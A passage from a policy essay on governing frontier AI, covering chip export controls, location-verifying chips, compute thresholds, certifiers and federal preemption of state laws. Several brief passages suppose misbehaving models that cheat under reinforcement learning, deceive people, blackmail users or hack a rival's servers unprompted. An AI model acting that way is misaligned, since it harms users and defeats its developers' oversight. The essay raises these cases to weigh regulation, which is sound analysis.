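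Ball's other safeguards would act earlier. The commission would audit certifiers and periodically renew their licenses. The law could also make certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, bar people who recently worked in the industry from certifiers' boards, or limit how many of them a certifier employs. These rules would make it harder to recruit experts, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers or used to. It would be simpler for the government to assign certifiers to developers. That would remove the incentive to shop around, but also some of the competition that Ball and Hadfield and Clark are counting on.

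### An agreed limit on capability

Voluntary standards usually concern how carefully a company builds and tests its models. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies also agree to limit how far AI can exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards for the next level. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

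Such an agreement needs a way to measure capability. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a model gives the first word a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16, and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so under the agreement developers would promise not to go below a set minimum. Any company can calculate its model's perplexity, and companies can compare results if they use the same text and divide it into words the same way.

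Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, would be easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article. If Larkspur's model reached the perplexity limit, Larkspur could continue making it more capable without breaking the agreement. It would also rely more heavily on a method that rewards a model for results and sometimes teaches it to cheat.

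A better measure would still leave the problem of enforcement. Each developer would gain by secretly exceeding the limit while the others kept to it, so someone would have to check compliance. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law. Ball thinks even sharing safety information directly could put developers at legal risk, and proposes that the government or a private certifier act as a go-between. An agreement to limit capability would probably need at least that much official help, and perhaps a statute.

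## The case for oversight of chips and data centers

Safety statutes, lawsuits and industry agreements work best on companies that a government can reach. If a developer in China trains a dangerous model and publishes the weights, California will struggle to fine it, and an American who wins a lawsuit against it may never collect. But that developer needs many advanced chips, and American companies design the best ones. Supporters of compute oversight want governments to use this dependence to learn who is training large models and, if necessary, stop them.

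### Why chips are a point of control

Anyone who has a trained model can copy it for almost nothing, because it is a computer file. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, so an inspector can count them, and a chip being used to train one company's model can't train another's at the same time.

Frontier training also takes more chips than a company could easily hide. Larkspur, the imaginary American developer, used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train its model. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, manages roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a large training run, so a single chip would need about 9,500 years. To finish in 100 days, Larkspur would need about 35,000 H100s, which would draw around 50 megawatts. Newer chips are faster, but Larkspur would still need thousands of them.

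Very few companies can supply leading AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon.

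Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend on huge amounts of computing in one place. If better algorithms greatly reduced the computing needed for training, or developers learned to spread training over many small sites, chips would be a weaker point of control.

### One training run, from the factory to the finished model

Suppose Beishan, an imaginary Chinese developer, wants to train a model as large as Larkspur's. A government could restrict the machines that make the chips Beishan needs. It could also refuse an export license at the point of sale, when the seller knows who the buyer is and how many chips it wants.

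If Beishan gets the chips, it has to put them in a building with an unusually large power supply, which satellites can often spot. If it rents chips instead, the data center's operator knows who pays the bill. Even without reading Beishan's data, the operator can see that one customer has kept 35,000 chips busy for three months. A law could also require developers to report large training runs, though Beishan would have little reason to report one to Washington.

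Most of this leverage ends once the model is trained, because Beishan can run copies of it on a small fraction of the chips used to train it. If Beishan publishes the weights, anyone else can do the same.

| Stage | What a government could see or stop | American law in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Sale and repair of chipmaking machines | Export controls; Congress may tighten them |
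| Chip sale | The buyer and the quantity | Exports to China and many other countries need a license |
| Data center | Where the chips are | Congress may require checks on exported chips |
| Cloud customer | Who rents a large block of chips | License needed if the block serves a Chinese-owned company |
| Training run | Its size, date and safety tests | No federal duty to report since January 2025 |

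### Export controls and rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, first restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. It extended the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls are mainly a tool of rivalry with China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes their purpose as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing needed for frontier models, whether military or civilian. The restrictions apply to Chinese developers regardless of how careful they are.

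The policy has also changed direction several times. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set up worldwide chip licensing and controlled exports of some model weights. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the framework. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules on some chips for China, replacing a presumption that officials would refuse a license with case-by-case review. Under the revision, a seller can ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it ships to American customers, and the buyer must screen out unauthorized remote users.

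Beishan can't avoid these rules by buying through a subsidiary in Malaysia. The bureau confirmed in May 2026 that the license requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But Beishan could try to rent chips from a Malaysian company that had bought them.

A new rule on rented computing, in force since November 19, 2026, requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, well below the scale of frontier training. Larkspur's training run would take more than twelve years on that many chips. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts using them this way,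 and data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. Separately, the rule requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

In effect, cloud companies now have to check who ultimately owns their large customers. Beishan might try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of 50 unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work for experiments or for running a finished model. The check also concerns the customer's nationality rather than its conduct, so an American developer that skipped every safety test could rent an entire data center.

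### Reporting large training runs

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer to a safety rule. Belfield lists four duties it imposed: to notify the government before a frontier training run, describe the security around it, report large data centers and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. The order applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

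The federal government has no general right to learn that an American company is training a frontier model. The voluntary review that Trump created in June 2026 takes place only shortly before release. In the European Union, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

Reporting is the cheapest of these tools and probably the easiest to enforce in the United States. A few cloud companies and developers run nearly all the large American clusters, and they would have to hide tens of thousands of chips to evade the rule. Officials would know which companies to question months before a release, though reporting alone wouldn't make any model safer.

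### Chips that confirm where they are

An export license specifies where a chip may go, but a smuggler can divert it. Location verification would let officials check where the chip is. In the most discussed version, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded request, and the chip responds using a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, the response time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. If a server in Singapore receives the response within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometers and can't be in Shenzhen, which is more than 2,000 kilometers away.

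A slow response is weaker evidence, because network congestion also causes delays. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, or it may be broken or unplugged. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, therefore recommends combining these signals with physical inspections. It finds that the system would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial" price, but that it has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. One limit is that Beishan can use a chip over the internet while the chip remains at its licensed location.

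The industry has disagreed about whether such checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "potentially infeasible". Rep. Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On November 30 Nvidia announced it would require foreign companies that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its own tracking software.

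Congress may soon settle the matter. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but as of December 4 it had not passed this one or published the final text.

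The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines and require American permission to service some machines already in China.

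The Chip Security Act may be weaker than it sounds. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Rehman has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors rely on short notice for the same reason.

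### Chips in exchange for safety rules

Belfield would use chips as a reward as well as a restriction. Within a country, only developers that submitted to oversight could gather enough chips for a frontier training run. If Larkspur refused to assess the risks of its next model, it would lose access to the chips, which might worry it more than a $1 million fine.

An International AI Agency would set safeguards and check whether each country's rules met them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. A separate treaty would bar exports of the most advanced chips to countries without certified rules. China could buy these chips if inspectors confirmed that it made Beishan test its models and protect their weights from theft. No American statute could make Beishan do either, which is the best argument for treating compute oversight as more than a supplement to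 domestic law.

The United States has set partial precedents. In October 2024 it began pre-approving foreign data centers that met standards for physical and computer security, according to *Export License Exception Expanded*. The Biden administration's 2025 framework was meant to give advanced chips to countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. But protecting a data center from theft is very different from testing whether a model can help make a pathogen.

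The United States now withholds chips from China because China is a rival. A safety treaty would require it to sell China those chips once China had adopted acceptable rules, and few of the senators who back the defense bill's measures seem likely to agree. If China expects to be refused anyway, it has no reason to accept inspectors and a strong reason to build its own chips. The threat to withhold chips also weakens after delivery, because the chips China already owns will work for years even if it later breaks the rules.

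### Smuggling and the three-month gap

Export controls have been in force for four years, but they have not stopped chip smuggling. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, as quoted by Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had obeyed the rules. He had not acknowledged the smuggling before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). CSET considers the diversion of chips to China indisputable but says nobody knows the exact volume. Renting access to chips was another way around the controls, and the Commerce Department gave this as its reason for the November rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to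 American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Chinese developers have also stayed close to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used benchmark scores to calculate that, on December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap may be wider for some dangerous abilities. In October, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

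Any national safety rule is seriously limited if criminals can get equally capable models from other countries. Suppose California makes the developer Larkspur add excellent filters to a model that can help with cyberattacks. Six months later, a criminal may be able to download a Chinese model that is just as good and remove any filters it has. Larkspur's filters would still have been useful, because they gave other companies time to repair their software, but they would not have stopped criminals from eventually getting the same ability.

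The chip controls did not stop smuggling or keep Chinese developers years behind. It is unclear whether they slowed those developers at all, because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built if they could have bought every chip they wanted. They might have caught up or taken the lead. On the other hand, the shortage may have pushed them to find more efficient methods, and chip controls do not prevent them from learning from published research or training on the outputs of American models.

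A rough calculation shows why even effective controls might leave only a small gap. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball expects the cost of a given capability to fall about tenfold within a year. If that continues, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing will be about a year behind, and one with half will be less than four months behind. Controls that halved Beishan's computing could therefore produce roughly the gap that Raschka found. Several other causes could produce the same gap, so its size alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

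The gap also doesn't measure how many copies of a model each country can run. A country with more chips can run more copies of an equally good model, which matters when thousands of agents work on a problem together. Washington also loosened some controls in 2026 and didn't address rented chips until November, so the record doesn't show how well strict, consistently enforced controls would work. The record is still evidence against any plan that depends on denying rivals frontier models for long, but it is much weaker evidence against domestic reporting rules, which don't require keeping chips away from anyone.

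### Privacy and concentrated power

A cloud company that watches for dangerous training runs might also learn its customers' trade secrets. If a chip reports its location to American officials, foreign buyers may suspect that it can also report other information or that the officials can switch it off.

Regulators can oversee chips without learning what they are computing. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends random chips a cryptographic puzzle. A chip that doesn't solve it in time may be busy with an unreported training run, and the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. CSET recommends that an independent, government-certified body run the servers that check chips' locations. These measures protect the contents of a customer's work well, but protect its timing less completely, since a competitor would pay to know that Larkspur had just started using 35,000 chips.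 Most people would not be affected, because hardly anyone rents computing on that scale.

The objection about power is harder to answer, because whoever decides who gets chips can decide which companies and countries may build frontier AI. Beijing called the defense bill's measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and friendly governments may also dislike needing Washington's permission. Belfield's most ambitious proposal would move frontier training into a single project run by the United States, its allies and private companies. He argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to big technology companies or to one state. However, the project would have no rival to check its mistakes or abuses.

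Supporters can reply that power is already concentrated, since a few companies now decide who gets scarce chips and answer mainly to their shareholders. A public rule could at least include published criteria and a right of appeal. Ball doubts that anyone could achieve absolute control over AI development and wants governance to aim for "a modicum of order".

Published criteria matter a great deal because export law gives officials wide discretion, as the June 2026 action against Anthropic's models showed. A duty to report large training runs would give officials much less power over developers than a license requirement for every large chip purchase.

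## The case against rules aimed at models

Safety frameworks, audits and chip licenses all burden whoever builds a large model, before anyone has done harm with it. Critics object to this for different reasons. Some think the law should punish harmful uses and leave models alone. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the large companies that build frontier models. Other critics think that any new rule would cost more than it saves. People often merge these positions because each is a reason to oppose a bill like S.B. 1047, but they lead to very different policies. A supporter of company-based regulation could want yearly audits or even licenses, while someone worried about costs might want no statute at all.

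A hard case for all of them is a model used only inside the company that built it. Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer, trains a model that is extremely good at hacking and decides not to release it. Larkspur's engineers use it to write software, and its finance team uses it to trade. Customers have no access to the model, but thieves could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could do something nobody at Larkspur asked for.

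### Punishing harmful uses

A model that finds holes in software can help a hospital repair its computers or help a gang break into them. Because only the gang commits a crime, supporters of use-based regulation conclude that the law should regulate how models are used. Many harmful acts, such as identity fraud, are already illegal, so prosecutors can bring cases without a new statute. Legislators don't have to guess which models will be dangerous, and developers can experiment without a license. Newsom made part of this argument when he objected that S.B. 1047 would apply strict standards to a model's most basic functions.

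New laws about particular uses of AI can cost careful companies much more than the enforcement of existing laws, which costs them very little. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is H.B. 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect a consumer's access to a job, a loan, insurance or other services. A company might have needed a plan and an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. It might also have needed them if a chatbot had helped to write the job description.

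Rules like these fall on every business that uses AI, while the United States has only five to ten frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan, citing the researcher Jeffrey Ding, add that an economy gains from a general-purpose technology mainly when many people adopt it and find new uses for it. If every use needs paperwork, senior managers will decide how AI is used and fewer people will experiment.

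H.B. 1709 is a good warning about broad use rules, but it was a civil rights bill and had little to do with catastrophes. A law against using AI to attack hospitals would not require anyone to write impact assessments. The bill is therefore not an argument against the view that prosecutors should only enforce the criminal law.

The case against rules aimed at models is weaker for dangers that users can't see. A model may learn during training, before anyone uses it, to deceive people, and its customers will have little ability to detect this. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that regulating users makes little sense if the worry is that an AI might blackmail them.

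A use rule would address only some of the risks from Larkspur's secret model. Larkspur is a user as well as a developer, so securities law applies to its trading, and hacking law applies to an engineer who tells the model to break into a rival's servers. But neither law requires Larkspur to protect the model from thieves or check whether it is hiding something. If the model breaks into the rival's servers unprompted, prosecutors may struggle to show that anyone at Larkspur intended it. In most of these cases, authorities would act only after the damage was done.

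### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree about liability, since Ball would limit some lawsuits in exchange for certification, but they agree on whom a frontier safety statute should cover. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to do so in this one. The figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or require both high spending and a large model. Such details affect which companies are covered. If Larkspur spends $400 million a year, the sample text doesn't cover it, but the FRONTIER Act would add up three years of spending, for a total of $1.2 billion, and require a yearly audit.

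Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI with finance. American law regulates many banks and insurers as companies, with duties that vary by features such as size, whereas drug regulators approve one product at a time. Product approval suits drugs because they take years to develop and because a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. AI seems closer to banking in this respect. A model that passed every test may become dangerous a month later because someone has found a way past its filters or planted hidden instructions on web pages it reads.

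The comparison with bank supervision is less helpful for judging whether officials could supervise AI. Bank examiners have balance sheets and long experience of how banks fail, but AI examiners would have nothing as good to work from.

One objection to model-based rules is that training compute is a poor guide to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan would object even to a better threshold, because it is hard to say what counts as a new model. Suppose the law makes a developer publish a report on each new model. The developer takes last month's model, trains it a little more, connects it to a search engine and lets it direct fifty copies of a smaller model. If every such change counts as a new model, the developer will write reports about trivial adjustments, but if fewer changes count, it may not have to report one that matters.

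Under their alternative, Larkspur would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or running, so nobody would have to decide where one model ended and the next began. It would also report between those dates if it made a decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk.

Some risks also have little to do with a particular model. A spy might steal the algorithm that makes Larkspur's training so efficient, or a new employee might sabotage the systems that monitor its models. Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, Larkspur might have a very capable agent without secret information about pathogens and a much weaker model with it. A rule that applied only to the first model might not cover the risk of using the two together.

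Legislators could instead regulate any model that showed a dangerous ability, but a developer could then avoid the law by not looking for such abilities. Ramakrishnan makes the same criticism of liability.

The company-based approach handles Larkspur's secret model best. If Larkspur spends enough, it comes under the law whether or not it releases anything, and its duties can extend to the trading desk, the security team and the research lab. But what Larkspur must do depends on what those duties are, and Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave them open. Their examples range from publishing information to constant inspection of the kind nuclear plants face. If the law only required Larkspur to report what it found, Larkspur could still choose not to look very hard.

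A spending threshold also misses dangerous models at companies that don't spend much. Ball has predicted elsewhere that the cost of a given capability will fall about tenfold within a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in two years, and a company that trained one in private would be far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They think strict rules on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help, so they would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure.

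They worry less that developers will split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, because banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few frontier developers the trick would be easy to spot.

American legislators have mostly combined the two approaches, using training compute to identify frontier models and a company's revenue or spending to decide which duties apply. S.B. 53's quarterly summaries already cover internal use. According to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would also make large developers report catastrophic risks from internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such a mixture a sensible intermediate step, so they disagree with the current statutes less than their criticism of S.B. 1047 suggests.

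### What the rules cost

Someone could accept all of this and still think no new rule is worth having. Developers would have to pay lawyers and auditors, customers might get useful models later, some startups might give up, and Chinese companies might gain ground. In return, the public would get a lower chance of disaster, but nobody can measure how much lower.

There are few good figures for the costs, partly because the laws are so new. Even California's has been in force for only eleven months. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue mostly from the wording of bills and don't estimate the cost of compliance in dollars.

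The limited evidence suggests that complying with S.B. 53 can be cheap. Bullock says that the law imposes very few obligations, and that Elon Musk's xAI meets them with a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms. That example shows only the minimum, and a careful company will spend more. But the major developers published frameworks before California required them to, so the law is responsible for only part of what they now spend.

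The European duties probably cost more because developers have to reduce risks as well as describe them. Estimates for the AI Act as a whole are a poor guide to how much more, because they also cover its rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the Act as evidence that rules on uses can be more onerous than rules on models.

The cost of delaying new models is likely to matter more than the cost of compliance, as a hypothetical calculation illustrates. Suppose ten developers each spend $20 million a year on compliance, for a total of $200 million, and a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage. The rules break even if they cut the yearly chance of disaster by one in 5,000. Now suppose compulsory tests also delay new models by a month, and a year's use of those models is worth $48 billion to the public. The delay costs $4 billion, which brings the total to $4.2 billion,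 so the rules have to cut the chance of disaster by about one in 240.

Delay is by far the larger cost in this example, but S.B. 53 doesn't have to cause any, because Larkspur can publish its report the same day it releases its model. The cost objection is therefore much stronger against mandatory tests or official approval than against disclosure.

The main duties in the state laws don't apply to small developers, but these developers face difficulty when they grow. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, compares audits and tests before release to a tollbooth that a startup reaches as it enters the frontier tier. She concludes that nobody can tell whether a plan protects newcomers or incumbents until it specifies the threshold and who pays.

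How a rule affects open-weight developers depends on what it requires. Writing a framework costs about the same whether or not a company publishes its weights. Reporting incidents may be easier for a company that publishes them, because it can't see what happens on other people's computers, and Khan considers this a gap in such rules. But a law that required developers to keep monitoring a model after release, or to be able to withdraw every copy, would in effect ban open weights.

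Competition with China makes delay more damaging. If American developers had to wait a month before each release, they would give up a third of the three-month lead that Sebastian Raschka calculated, though they could still work on their next models while they waited. Some duties might even protect the lead, such as a rule that made Larkspur guard its algorithms from foreign spies. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they are quite uncertain whether an American lead exists, how large it is, and which rules would erode or protect it.

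When Larkspur uses a model only internally, cost is a weak objection to reporting requirements but a stronger one to rules that slow the work. No customer is waiting for the model, and a confidential quarterly summary costs little to prepare. But if Larkspur uses the model to build its successor, a compulsory pause could delay that successor and everything built after it. Someone who opposes requiring even the summary has to rely on Larkspur's own caution or on lawsuits afterward, and product liability generally doesn't apply to a model that Larkspur never sold.

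### Congress, the president and the states

People who agree about a rule may still disagree about whether California or Congress should write it. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that two states could adopt the same compute threshold but count operations differently, so that a model is covered in one state but not the other. This hasn't yet become much of a problem, because the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are so similar. A patchwork of state laws seems more likely for rules about uses, since legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed bills with the same basic framework as H.B. 1709.

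Supporters of preemption first tried Congress, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Bullock says the moratorium would have replaced those rules with "essentially nothing". On December 11, 2025, President Trump instead signed an executive order telling the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only responsibility is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

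To overturn a state law, the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, which is difficult when Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI statute. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president has no authority to ban state AI regulation. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. Butler's group replied that the commission has no such power either.

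The courts haven't settled the matter. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before any judge ruled. The replacement relies mainly on notices, and Butler's group complains that it drops many safety and testing requirements. Even a weak lawsuit can be effective if a state would rather change its law than defend it.

The administration has also pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Levy's *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (2026) reports that legislators in both parties have kept writing state AI laws anyway.

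Only Congress can displace state AI laws broadly, and the proposals before it differ greatly in how much they would displace. The White House's March 2026 framework asked Congress to preempt state laws on developers' liability without creating a new rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV OnPoint* (2026). That would remove some state rules without necessarily replacing them with federal ones. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would displace state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to Mondaq's *The Trump America AI Act*. A lawyer quoted in IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* expects state rules on bias audits and automated decisions to remain in force.

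| Proposal | Effect on state law |
|---|---|
| White House framework, March 2026 | Would displace laws on AI developers' liability, among others |
| Trump America AI Act, March 2026 draft | Would displace laws on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk; would keep generally applicable laws |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Would adopt the main state rules federally, then displace state laws on the same risks |
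| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Would suspend laws on model development for three years; would keep laws on use |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Would displace laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Would displace weaker laws and keep stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 outline | Would let states go further |

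OpenAI calls its plan "reverse federalism". Congress would start from the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, add a mandatory CAISI evaluation before the release of the most capable models, and preempt state laws on the same risks. States could still legislate on matters such as youth protection and electricity. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but couldn't block its release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline.

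Khan warns that Congress could preempt the state laws years before the federal replacement works, because CAISI would still have to invent many of the tests. The gap might be smaller than this suggests, because disclosure is most of what the states now require, and she also says that Congress could start disclosure rules quickly by copying existing ones. Illinois's audits would be harder to replace. Courts might also spend years deciding which state laws concerned "the same frontier safety risks".

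The Great American AI Act draft is worded more broadly. For three years it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that a California law on disclosing training data would also be preempted.

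Bullock thinks judges would go further because they would look at what a state law does rather than how legislators worded it. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a case about California's ban on selling certain pork. The Supreme Court treated the ban as a regulation of slaughterhouses, which federal law didn't let the state impose. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down a state rule about what chatbots may say to children if companies could obey it only by changing how they trained their models. Bullock is more concerned about the stronger laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn today's minimum requirements into the maximum.

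There is still a good argument for federal rules. Bullock doubts that Illinois can run a demanding audit program for software companies in other states, while the Commerce Department has decades of experience writing and administering complicated rules. He would accept preemption if Congress displaced state laws only where it replaced them with rules at least as strong.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to that. It would bar new state obligations on developers only for disclosure, audits and incident reports, and would keep general laws, rules for businesses that deploy AI, protections for minors and states' own purchasing rules. It would still preempt S.B. 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. California's proposed shutdown procedures might survive because they fall outside those three areas, but its plan for independent testers probably wouldn't.

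On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. Courts or officials would have to decide which law was stronger. Suppose the federal law gave Larkspur 15 days to report an incident but covered near misses, while a state gave it 72 hours but covered only injuries. The state's deadline would be stricter, but the federal law would cover more incidents. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring the laws to be compared one duty at a time, though Larkspur might then have to follow parts of both.

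None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of the House in January, and they would probably find a national minimum easier to accept than a three-year suspension. But a minimum would give developers much less of the certainty that OpenAI wants from a federal law. Larkspur would have to meet it and would still need lawyers to follow state law in California, New York and Illinois.

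## Does training compute identify the dangerous models?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all use training compute to decide which models their frontier rules cover. If a dangerous model is trained with less compute than the threshold, the strictest duties in those laws may not apply to it.

### Why legislators chose compute

Ideally, a law would cover whichever models had dangerous abilities. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and some duties, such as protecting the weights from thieves, have to begin before training ends. A developer knows the training compute much earlier than it can test the model's abilities, because it has to plan the run.

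For an ordinary language model, engineers use a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer, plans a model with 670 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. The original run will take about 6 × (6.7 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 8 × 10^25 operations. Larkspur therefore knows before it rents any chips that the run will be well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and slightly below California's 10^26.

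Outsiders can make a rougher estimate from the chips. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older chip that can do 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 a week. A cloud company can multiply the weekly figure by the number of chips and weeks a customer rented to find the most computing the customer could have done.

Compute was also a reasonable guide to capability. Researchers had found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and how well it predicts text, and models that predict text better tend to be better at other tasks. Because computing is expensive, a high threshold also spares small companies. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million and 10^25 cost about $14 million.

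### The argument in 2024

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, call compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risks. They defend it only as a first filter. A developer that crossed a compute threshold would have to notify the government and test its model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. The developer of a large but harmless model would have to do some tests and paperwork. They also think the threshold is hard to evade, since a developer that uses less compute to stay below it will usually end up with a weaker model.

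Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, questioned whether compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to the limited role that thresholds should have.

That reply works for false alarms, which are acceptable in a first filter, but not for dangerous models below the threshold, which the law never requires anyone to test. The defense therefore depends on setting and keeping the threshold low enough to include nearly all the dangerous models. Heim and Koessler knew that better algorithms would weaken the link between compute and risk, but thought this might happen gradually.

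### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

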